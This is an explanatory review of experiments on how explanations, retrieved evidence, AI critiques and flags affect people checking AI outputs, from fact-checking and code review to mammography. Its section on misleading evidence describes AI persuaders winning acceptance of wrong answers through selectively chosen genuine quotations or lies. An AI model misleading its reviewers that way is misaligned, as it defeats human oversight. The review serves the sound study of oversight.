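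Some explanations can show that an answer is right but not that it is wrong. Suppose the question is whether a maze has any way out, and the AI says yes and draws a route through a wall. The reviewer now knows that the route is wrong but not whether the answer is, and may reject a correct answer because of a bad explanation. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, even a correct route to one exit doesn't show whether that exit is the nearest. Fok and Weld expect that a reviewer would need the shortest route to each exit, though they did not test this.

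Verifiable explanations could make even an inaccurate AI useful. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI is right only 10% of the time, but a person can always tell from its explanations when it is right. Someone who would solve 80% of the problems alone can accept the AI's correct answers and work out the rest alone, for an expected score of 82%.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people working alone. In the other 24, they did so only three times, and in those three cases people working with the AI did just as well without the explanations.

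The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and some of those decisions are debatable. For example, they counted written arguments about law-school admission questions as unverifiable, but ChatGPT-5's explanations helped people with such questions in the small experiment by Cohen and colleagues. Whether an explanation can be verified may depend on how good the AI is and how capable the reader is.

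Fok and Weld also object to calling every accepted AI error over-reliance, and would instead judge reliance by whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right. That is a fair standard for the reviewer's conduct, but an organisation that employs reviewers to catch rare errors still needs to know how many they catch.

### Step-by-step and interactive formats

Helena Vasconcelos said in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers had few explanation methods that made checking much easier than doing the task, and added, "Maybe we need to build some." Several groups have since redesigned the step-by-step solutions that language models write for school maths problems, to try to make mistakes easier to spot.

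The most encouraging results come from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 125 American undergraduates each saw ten solutions. Some saw them as plain text, and others saw them in one of three interactive formats that showed the problem beside the solution and marked each quantity in a different colour.

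| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines of simplified computer code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram linking the steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students were significantly more accurate on both measures with all three interactive formats than with plain text, but not significantly faster with any of them. However, nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. The interactive formats may therefore have raised scores by making students more willing to reject solutions. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment could barely measure how often students rejected correct ones. Greater willingness to reject is a harder way to explain the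 gain in finding the faulty step, because students still had to pick the right step out of four or more.

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) found no such benefit when half the solutions were wrong. The 80 online participants each checked four solutions to problems of the same kind. Some participants saw solutions in which each step restated everything needed to check it, and a click showed which earlier steps it depended on. They rated this format more useful and easier to use than an ordinary step-by-step solution. But they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for people who saw the ordinary format, a difference that was not significant.

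Schröppel also reports that only 13 of the 37 people with the new format recognised at least one wrong solution, compared with 24 of the 43 with the ordinary one. That gap could be chance too, but it gives no sign of an improvement. The new solutions were about three times as long, and Schröppel suggests that the extra reading may have cancelled the benefit. Checking a whole solution may have taken more effort even if each step was easier to check.

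When reviewers check faster, they can also check less well. In *HoT*, short for "highlighted chain of thought", Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) used matching colours to link facts in a model's solution to the same facts in the question. They asked 63 students to judge ten solutions each, with up to two minutes for each one. Half the solutions in the pool were wrong.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
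|---|---|---|
| Average time | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Catch rate | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| False alarm rate | 21.2% | 15.5% |
| d′ | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| c | 0.11 | 0.45 |

The last two rows are calculated from the average rates. With highlights, students were more likely to accept solutions and somewhat worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. Nguyen and colleagues still expect highlights to improve overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. Their figures imply an improvement if the model is right more than about 75% of the time.

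The content of the highlights may explain this. Matching colours make it easy to confirm that the model copied the numbers correctly from the question, but they don't show whether it then used them correctly. Students may have seen that everything matched and stopped before doing the harder check that would have exposed the error.

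## Is it safer to show reviewers evidence than a verdict?

A reviewer who is shown a verdict can adopt it without reading anything else. A designer could instead have the AI do the tasks it does quickly, such as searching and quoting, but hide its conclusion so that the reviewer has to reach one.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* by showing different people different parts of an AI fact-checker's output.

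### An AI fact-checker in pieces

The reviewers checked 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's chatbot Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a typical example, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the reviewer has to decide whether it is accurate that certain nutrients "act as fertilizers for algae". Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence, and Jain and colleagues treated their majority verdict as correct. The reviewers came from Prolific, had no particular skill in fact-checking, and could search the web.

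The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence for and against them, selected quotations, explained how they related to each claim, and gave its verdicts.

| Part | What the reviewer saw |
|---|---|
| Search results | The queries, the pages they found and a short extract from each |
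| Evidence | A few selected quotations, with links |
| Reasoning | The separate claims, and how the evidence bore on each |
| Judgments | A verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence |
| Confidence | A rating such as "low (65%)" |

A program checked that every quotation matched the search results word for word, so the assistant could choose a misleading quotation but not make one up.

### Which sentences need a person?

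The assistant judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual reviewers working unaided. Adding reviewers would make the results worse unless they handled the sentences where the assistant was weakest.

Jain and colleagues found those sentences by running the assistant 50 times on each one and discarding badly formatted outputs, which left about 33. The most common verdict became the assistant's answer, and the share of outputs that agreed with it became the confidence score. If 20 of 33 outputs called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 61%. They kept the assistant's answer when the confidence was above 62% and had people judge the rest.

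This rule sent 280 sentences to people. The assistant was right on 60.5% of them, while the majority vote of several unaided reviewers was right on 71.3%. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the assistant's answers for the rest raised accuracy across all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

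Routing works here because the assistant's confidence score helps predict when it is wrong, and because people's accuracy falls less than the assistant's on difficult sentences. But routing doesn't catch the mistakes the assistant makes confidently. The published accuracy figures imply that the assistant misjudged about 236 sentences, about 125 of which no person saw. Sending more sentences to people would let them see more of these mistakes, but it would also give them many sentences that the assistant judges better than they do.

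Routing also changes what the reviewer needs from an aid. The assistant is wrong on about 40% of the uncertain cases, so a reviewer who sees only those should give its verdict much less weight than its overall record suggests.

### Evidence without a conclusion

The main experiment compared ten groups of reviewers. One group worked unaided. Another saw only the search results, and a third saw those results with the selected evidence. Six groups saw combinations that included the reasoning, the judgments or the confidence score. The last group saw two complete outputs arguing for opposite verdicts.

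Only the display of search results with evidence significantly improved performance over working unaided on the 280 uncertain sentences (p = 0.023). The table compares it with the display that added reasoning and judgments.

| Shown to the reviewer | All 280 sentences | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
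| Search results, evidence, reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

(A figure caption in the paper gives the unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but 67.3% is the figure in the text and the one that fits the split between right and wrong verdicts. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.)

The evidence helped people when the assistant's hidden verdict was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. Showing reasoning with judgments produced the largest gain in accuracy when the assistant was right and the largest loss when it was wrong, so these nearly cancelled out. Jain and colleagues count over-reliance only where aided reviewers did worse than unaided ones on the sentences the assistant had misjudged. By that standard, people over-relied on three displays, all of which paired the judgments with apparent support (reasoning, a confidence score or both).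 Judgments alone and reasoning without judgments also lowered accuracy on those sentences, but not significantly.

These reviewers' instructions included a warning that the assistant made mistakes, the display included advice to be careful, and every verdict came with a note that it could be incorrect. Since every aided group had warnings, the experiment can't show whether the warnings helped, but they did not prevent over-reliance.

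There might still be a case for showing the verdict if the assistant were right more often. Suppose the rates in the table held for other sentences, and let *p* be the share of the assistant's verdicts that are right. The expected accuracy, in per cent, would then be

Search results and evidence: 64 + 15.3*p*

With reasoning and judgments added: 45 + 41*p*

Assistant alone: 100*p*

Showing evidence works better than showing the verdict until *p* reaches about 0.74. Once *p* passes about 0.76, the assistant alone does better than people using either display. On these numbers, showing someone the verdict and asking them to check it is the best policy only between about 0.74 and 0.76. The exact thresholds mean little, because the rates would probably shift on easier sentences. But the general problem is likely to remain, because an assistant accurate enough to make its verdict worth following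 may also be accurate enough to do without this kind of reviewer.

The headline result is less certain than it looks. Nine aided groups were each compared with the unaided one, and if no aid had any effect, nine independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 37% of the time. Evidence also did not differ significantly in overall accuracy from the other aids, except that it beat the opposing outputs and the display of judgments with confidence. The contrast on sentences that the assistant misjudged is much firmer (p < 0.001 for both displays that combined reasoning with judgments).

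Jain and colleagues also point out that a wrong verdict can rest on sound evidence. The assistant may find the right page, quote the right sentence and then misread it. Such a case counts as "wrong" in the table, although a reviewer who sees only the quotation still gets useful evidence. The 64.0% therefore measures how people cope with a mixture of good and bad evidence from which the assistant drew the wrong conclusion, rather than with bad evidence alone.

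The published results also don't give a catch rate, meaning the share of Gemini's errors that reviewers found, because they are split by whether the assistant was right about a sentence, not by whether Gemini's sentence was accurate. Evidence may have helped reviewers find more of Gemini's errors or reject fewer accurate sentences, and readers cannot tell which from the published averages.

Evidence did not save time either. Every aid made people slower than they were unaided, and the search results alone slowed them most, without improving their accuracy. Perhaps people had to read all the results to find the relevant line, which the selected quotations would have shown them directly.

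### When the reviewers got better

Jain and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment with the whole pool of participants, including people who had done the task before. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1%. Experience seems to have helped these reviewers about as much as the evidence had helped the earlier ones, though the people who came back may also have been the more capable ones.

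With these stronger reviewers, evidence no longer made a significant difference. The complete display, with reasoning, judgments and confidence, now reduced accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004). The same display without the confidence score had no significant effect.

So whether showing evidence helps depends on who is reviewing. Evidence may mainly make up for a skill that new reviewers lack, such as knowing what to search for, and that reviewers also gain with practice. A verdict becomes a worse influence as reviewers improve, because they give up better judgement of their own when they defer to it. However, the two waves differed in more than experience. People could also take part in several of the later experiments, so some "unaided" reviewers may have learned from the aids.

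Reviewers who saw the assistant's verdicts did worse on the sentences it had misjudged, even when they were paid for accuracy. In a separate set of groups, reviewers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. The bonus raised unaided reviewers' accuracy on the misjudged sentences from 61.4% to 67.1%. But among reviewers offered the bonus, the odds of judging such a sentence correctly were about a third as high for those who saw the assistant's reasoning and judgments as for those who worked unaided. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the argument by Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose maze-solvers relied on wrong suggestions less when accuracy paid more. One difference is that anyone who looked at a drawn route could see the error, whereas studying a well-argued fact-check more closely may only make a reviewer more convinced.

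The same caution applies to the combined system's best score. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when evidence-aided reviewers decided the uncertain sentences by majority vote, compared with 89.3% with unaided reviewers and 87.7% for the assistant alone. But Jain and colleagues had opened the evidence-aided run to all earlier participants, and they suggest that practice may explain part of the high score. In the later wave, which had an unaided group recruited under matching conditions, the combined scores were 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without, a difference of about four sentences in 1,918. Most of the dependable gain comes from sending the right sentences to people, and much less comes from the evidence they are shown.

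### Passages, documents and explanations

The pattern might not hold when a reviewer has to check an answer against one document and can't search the web. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studied this situation by having 162 members of the public check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each article came with five answers, such as the study's location or main finding. The researchers had deliberately made 30% of the answers wrong by asking the model for plausible mistakes.

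One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that keyword search software picked as the best match for the answer. The third saw a language model's explanation and had no access to the article.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
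| Catch rate | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| False alarm rate | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| d′ | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The last four rows are approximate because they are calculated from the average accuracy and acceptance rates. People with explanations caught only about two in five wrong answers, while people with passages caught about four in five. Irons and colleagues confirm that the explanation group did significantly worse on wrong answers than either of the other groups. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so someone who looked only at that row might miss this difference and choose the explanation because it was fastest.

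The d′ values are close together, so the explanations did little to reduce people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But they made people far more willing to accept both. All three groups were equally confident in their judgements, so the people who saw explanations didn't realise they were missing more wrong answers.

This was a harsh test of explanations. The researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead. But participants read that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct, and they had no article to check the explanation against. An explanation from a model that was trying to find errors would presumably have done less harm.

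The passages were also at a disadvantage because the software searched for paragraphs resembling the answer. When the answer was wrong, it looked for whatever in the article came closest to supporting the mistake. This seems not to have mattered much, probably because the mistakes were made up. One wrong answer placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada, and no paragraph in an accurate article about Scotland would support that. If a mistake had distorted something in the article, the software might have found a paragraph that seemed to confirm it.

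Passages worked less well when an answer drew on several parts of the article, such as a list of threats or a summary of findings. People shown passages rejected more of these answers than people shown the full text. They were also less accurate, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the three paragraphs they saw covered only part of an answer, they may have rejected whatever they could not confirm. The full document may be worth the extra time for such answers.

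An earlier experiment showed a similar contrast between retrieved text and written explanations. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some workers saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, some saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation based on those paragraphs, and some saw both.

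| Shown with the claim | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People were about equally accurate overall with passages (73%) and explanations (74%), but they took two and a half minutes per claim with passages and one minute with explanations. People given both took 2.7 minutes, so they apparently read the passages, but when ChatGPT was wrong, they were less accurate than people given only the passages. That last difference is uncertain because each group had only 16 people, but it is in the same direction as the results of Jain and colleagues, who also found that adding a conclusion to the evidence undid some of the evidence's benefit.

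Written reasons do not always have this effect. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 208 people without specialist training saw eight claims. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents they could click to open. One group got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third got no real explanation. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

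People used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones. Neither kind of explanation changed these rates significantly. People who saw the verdict explained used 39% of the incorrect verdicts, compared with 32% for those who saw the uncertainty explained and 36% for those who saw no explanation. People who saw explanations were less likely to open every document. In the two groups with explanations, 55% and 57% did so, compared with 83% in the group without.

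Two features of the design may have kept the explanations from doing more harm. First, the explanations quoted the evidence and described how it related to the verdict, so a reader could compare the two, and several participants described spotting mistakes that way. Second, the documents were in the same window. Only three of the 208 participants never opened one, whereas most of the people Kim and colleagues tested never followed a link to a source.

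But every group saw the verdict, so the experiment can't show whether hiding it would have been better still. "Do more research" was also an easy choice because participants didn't have to do any, and a paid reviewer with a quota might choose it less often. Only four of the eight claims had incorrect verdicts, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that explanations are harmless.

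Evidence might work better if reviewers found it themselves. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 560 Americans true and false answers from language models. One group saw the top three Google results for each question, another ran its own search starting from a query typed in advance, and a control group saw only the answers. Both groups with search results rated the false answers as less accurate than the control group did. Only the people who searched for themselves also rated the true answers as more accurate, and they were more confident as well. This suggests that searching helped people tell true answers from false ones, whereas seeing the supplied results may have made them somewhat more suspicious of all answers. In both conditions the search started from the question rather than the AI's answer, which made it less likely to return only evidence that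 supported the answer.

### When the evidence misleads

All of this assumes that the evidence is at least roughly fair, but the sources an AI cites often don't even support its claims. Popular Science reports on a May 2026 study of tens of thousands of queries, in which the cited sources did not support 11% of Google's AI Overviews.

Citations can make an answer more believable even when nobody opens them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) describes an experiment in which people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports the same effect for incorrect and invented links in a representative sample of Americans. An unread citation acts like a verdict, because it increases the reviewer's trust in the answer without giving them any evidence to weigh.

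Opening the citation largely solves this problem. In the experiment with random citations, people who checked them trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations. An irrelevant source is easy to recognise, and a program like the one Jain and colleagues used can rule out invented quotations before a reviewer sees them.

A true quotation chosen to mislead is much harder to deal with, because checking it only confirms that it is genuine. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) gives examples from consultancy, a protocol in which one AI argues for an answer and a person decides whether to accept it. The questions were about a story that the AI had read and the person had not. AIs assigned to the wrong answer could often quote passages that seemed to support it and avoid those that would have refuted it. The researchers examined 161 wrong decisions,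 from consultancies and from debates between two AIs, and attributed 74 of them to people's failure to get the key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. Those people may have read every quotation carefully, but they never saw the text they needed.

Sometimes a claim misleads through its inference, not through what a quotation leaves out. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a study of how people check articles based on data, included a claim that correctly said dramas have the highest average rating on the film site IMDb, but concluded that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling. According to the study, this one claim caused most of the misjudgements of misleading claims. Participants recognised misleading claims in 15 of 29 verdicts, and an automatic checker did so in 12 of 29. Most of the misses were verdicts of "verified", as one would expect from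 someone who looked up the number and found that it was right.

Honest-looking evidence may be harder to assemble for a false answer than for a true one. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (2019), AI systems picked single sentences from a passage to persuade people of a given answer. Of two systems, the one better at supporting right answers persuaded people 82.5% of the time when the answer was right and 34.6% when it was wrong. Those models were small by today's standards, and a deceptive AI that succeeded a third of the time would still get many wrong answers accepted.

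Persuaders in more recent experiments have relied on falsehoods. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which AIs and people tried to talk others into a chosen answer. The researchers looked for persuaders who misled without saying anything false, and found them in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. They also found it hard to agree on which statements were misleading, so they probably missed some cases. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models with permission to lie could strengthen people's belief in a conspiracy theory as well as weaken it, but that models constrained to the truth could not promote one effectively. If persuaders depend largely on lies, verifying their quotations takes away a useful tool. But misleading without lying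 was rare in a setting where persuaders could also lie, and an AI whose quotations always had to be genuine would have more reason to learn selective quotation.

Evidence can unintentionally mislead reviewers when the search for it misses something. Si and colleagues found that their ten Wikipedia passages contained everything needed to settle a claim 81.5% of the time. When something was missing, people shown the passages were less accurate, and so was ChatGPT, which had worked from the same text. The evidence and the verdict therefore tend to fail together, and comparing them won't reveal what the search missed. Reviewers can also overlook what the passages do contain. One participant accepted the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times, despite noticing only a couple of tours in the passages and nothing about eleven. ChatGPT had listed nine tours from the same passages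 and correctly said that they did not support the claim.

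## Do AI-written critiques and flags help reviewers or narrow their search?

Reviewers can overlook a fault even when the evidence is in front of them, so another approach is to have an AI point it out. A critique lists what may be wrong with an answer, whereas an explanation defends it. A flag marks a suspicious phrase, line of code or area of a scan, usually without giving a reason. Both critiques and flags should help reviewers who accept answers too readily, because they give grounds for doubt and make checking quicker. For example, confirming that one line of a program contains a bug usually takes less work than searching the whole program.

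However, a false flag may lead the reviewer to reject something correct. The reviewer may also search the unflagged parts less carefully, which invites omission errors. Suppose an AI flags a share *s* of the errors, and the reviewer catches a share *F* of the flagged errors and *U* of the unflagged ones. The overall catch rate is

*sF* + (1 − *s*)*U*

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors unaided. With AI flags, the reviewer catches 90% of flagged errors but only 40% of the others. If the AI flags 70% of errors, the overall catch rate rises to 75%. If it flags 30%, the rate falls to 55%. In this example, the flags help only if the AI flags more than 40% of errors.

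### Finding more faults

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early OpenAI test of critiques on summaries. The researchers asked paid labelers to list everything wrong with a summary of one aspect of a long text. In one example, the summary of a story about a helpful king describes a medieval kingdom, but the story turns out to take place in the video game Minecraft. The critique points out that the summary should mention the game.

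Half the labelers worked alone, and the other half saw up to eight critiques from a language model, which they could adopt with a click. The model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote the rest. These people wrote some summaries honestly and others with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, and later judged whether the labelers had found the flaw.

| Deliberately misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
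|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of labelers' criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary | about 0.2 | about 0.4 |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. The critiques clearly helped labelers find the planted flaws and added almost no time to their work. The share of invalid criticisms barely changed, but labelers made more criticisms overall, so they also made more invalid ones per summary. Saunders and colleagues did not report how often labelers found the planted flaw when none of the model's critiques mentioned it, so we can't tell from the study whether the critiques narrowed labelers' search.

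OpenAI later trained a stronger critic, CriticGPT, to review code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors then reviewed the code, either alone or starting from CriticGPT's comments. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

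In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only that the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass. It then raised several other points about the same code and exaggerated how serious they were.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone, but it also invented more bugs and raised more trivial points. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone, though no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, and they included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they seem to have helped mainly by filtering out bad criticisms.

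A longer critique is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by making CriticGPT write more or fewer comments, but they did not know which setting would be best for training an AI on the reviewers' judgements.

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who rated "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The gap probably exaggerates how much the critiques helped reviewers, because the first group included only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Nobody had established which answers were really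 flawed either, so in some of the 24% of cases, a false critique may have persuaded the reviewer.

### Choosing the better answer

In both studies, critiques helped people list faults, but helped much less when they had to decide which of two answers was better. McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems. In each pair, one solution passed a set of automatic tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working solution and could not run the code. Critiques made no significant difference. The critic was an early version and seems to have missed the bugs that mattered.

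Saunders and colleagues had first tried a similar comparison and abandoned it. Human-written critiques significantly improved the labelers' choices between answers, but any improvement from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests labelers could use good critiques and the model's were not good enough. The evidence is limited, though, because the "correct" choice was whatever a group of five unaided labelers preferred.

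Helping a reviewer choose between two answers is harder than helping one list faults, because the critic has to treat the answers differently. If it finds ten plausible faults in each, it may help a reviewer list faults but is almost no help in choosing. A lay reviewer who must accept or reject an answer faces much the same difficulty. Saunders and colleagues' model always produced a critique when asked, even for a perfect answer, so the existence of a critique is not evidence of a fault.

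### Starting from an AI's code review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested what happens when programmers receive an AI's review before writing their own. They planted 48 problems in 12 short programs, ranging from misleading documentation to bugs that produced wrong results. Twenty-nine developers, with an average of 11 years' programming experience, wrote 72 reviews. They wrote a third of them without help, a third starting from a review by ChatGPT, and a third starting from a review that covered every planted problem. The researchers had written that last kind themselves but told the developers that it came from an AI.

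| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on, in total | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews led developers to report more problems, but not more of the planted ones, which independent programmers had rated as the most serious. Developers kept 89% of the problems ChatGPT reported. The extra problems were mostly minor, such as a suggestion to add comments to code that was already clear. In one program, ChatGPT missed a bug that made conversions to base 16 use base 8. The AI reviews didn't save time either, since the times in the table are longer with them, although the differences were not significant.

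The line counts show where developers looked, or at least where they commented. Individual reviews covered about as many lines with ChatGPT's help as without it. But developers who worked alone commented on different parts of a program from one another, while those with an AI review mostly commented on the parts it mentioned. A second reviewer would therefore add less if both reviewers had started from the same AI review.

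The published averages also allow an estimate of the share of unflagged problems that developers found. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If developers kept all of those and reported 50% in total, they found about 14% of the problems ChatGPT had missed (8 of the remaining 58 percentage points). If they dropped some of its correct comments, the figure could be a little over 20%. Developers without help found half of all the planted problems, but the problems ChatGPT missed may have been harder to find. The estimate is also rough because it mixes averages with medians.

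The experiment was too small to show whether ChatGPT's reviews helped overall. The best estimate is that they had no effect on the odds of finding a planted problem, but the 95% interval runs from roughly halving the odds to roughly doubling them.

A small set of tests without human reviewers suggests which problems an AI review is likely to miss. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, on every attempt. Its detection rate for bugs that only someone who knew the subject would recognise ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known values. In all five attempts, Claude raised a concern about whether the data were in order but declared the function correct. A lay reviewer who followed up that concern would have been looking in the wrong place, and probably could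 not have found the real error alone.

Two recent workplace studies provide evidence about the burden on reviewers, but these results don't show whether reviewers caught more bugs. In a randomised trial at Meta, described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviewers saw patches that an AI had written in response to their comments. They felt responsible for checking the patches as well as the original code, and total review time rose by 3%, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.095). The increase disappeared when Meta collapsed the patches so that reviewers saw them only if they chose to. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 53% of developers reported AI comments that were too long or complex, and 39% reported too many comments.

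### Flags in translations

Professional translators often correct machine translations, and software can highlight the words most likely to be wrong. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 translators correct Italian or Dutch translations of the same English texts. Some saw no highlights. The others saw highlights from one of two AI methods, or highlights on the words that several earlier translators had changed.

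The researchers planted 13 critical errors, for instance by reversing the meaning of a statement. Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of them than translators without. Yet most said the highlights did not help them find errors they would otherwise have missed. The highlights also did not consistently make translators faster.

The table shows how much text translators changed outside the highlights. The figures are ranges across the three kinds of highlight, some of them calculated from published ratios.

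| Share of text changed | Translators without highlights | Translators with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, highlighted text | 22–28% | 20–26% |
| Dutch, other text | 11–12% | 6–8% |
| Italian, highlighted text | 11–18% | 25–37% |
| Italian, other text | 3–4% | 8–14% |

The Dutch figures are what we would expect if flags narrowed the search. Translators who saw highlights changed the highlighted passages about as often as colleagues who saw the same passages without highlights, but they changed the rest of the text much less. In Italian, highlights went with more changes everywhere, perhaps because they made translators more suspicious of the whole text. Only three people in each language worked without highlights, so their personal habits could account for much of the difference. The changes also weren't necessarily corrections.

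In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) tested whether translators who are given an AI's error marks still catch errors the AI left unmarked. Professional translators, some starting from the AI's marks, marked the errors in German translations and then scored the translations. The researchers corrupted a few translations so badly that parts made no sense, and made sure the AI left those parts unmarked. Translators who had AI marks elsewhere marked the nonsense 71% of the time, compared with 56% for translators without any AI marks.

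This result seems to contradict the idea that flags narrow attention, but the translators' scores support that idea. Those without AI marks gave the corrupted version a lower score than the original 86% of the time, compared with 76% for those with AI marks. Many people without AI marks apparently noticed the nonsense but did not mark it, so the AI's marks may mainly have encouraged people to mark more. Nonsense is also much easier to spot than a fluent mistake. The translators did react to the AI's failures, accepting 84% of its marks in the text just before a corrupted passage and 73% just after.

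### Cancers that the software did not mark

The clearest evidence on unflagged errors comes from breast screening. Long before today's AI models, software was marking suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays) for radiologists to inspect.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) summarises earlier experiments in which people with no medical training looked for cancers with the help of software. They found more cancers when the software marked them correctly, but missed many more when it marked the wrong place or nothing at all. Eye-movement studies gave similar evidence of over-reliance.

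Kunar avoids a problem with the code-review experiment by placing the cancers and the marks herself instead of using a real detection program. The unmarked cancers should therefore be no harder to see than the marked ones. In the 2022 experiments, each condition had 1,000 images, 100 with a cancer. The marks were right for 60 of the cancers, in the wrong place for 20 and absent for 20. Readers missed fewer cancers overall, and raised no more false alarms, when they searched each image before the marks appeared than when the marks were there from the start. When readers could choose whether to see the marks, they asked for them only 34% of the time.

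Rare targets make the problem worse. Kunar cites a visual search experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when they appeared half the time, 16% when they appeared one time in ten, and 30% when they appeared one time in a hundred. In many experiments on AI oversight, a third or half of the outputs are wrong, so the results may overstate how well reviewers would do with a system that seldom errs.

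Radiologists did not clearly become more discerning with early software either. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms. Of these sets, 31 came from women who were diagnosed with cancer only after a screening had found nothing. The software marked 16 of the 31 cancers.

| | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
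| Cancers identified | 32.2% | 42.1% |
| Women without cancer recalled for more tests | 16.9% | 23.9% |
| d′ | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| c | 0.71 | 0.45 |

The last two rows are calculated from the first two. The marks made radiologists more willing to recall women, but hardly changed how well they told cancer from healthy tissue. Radiologists might have got the same benefit from a general instruction to recall more women.

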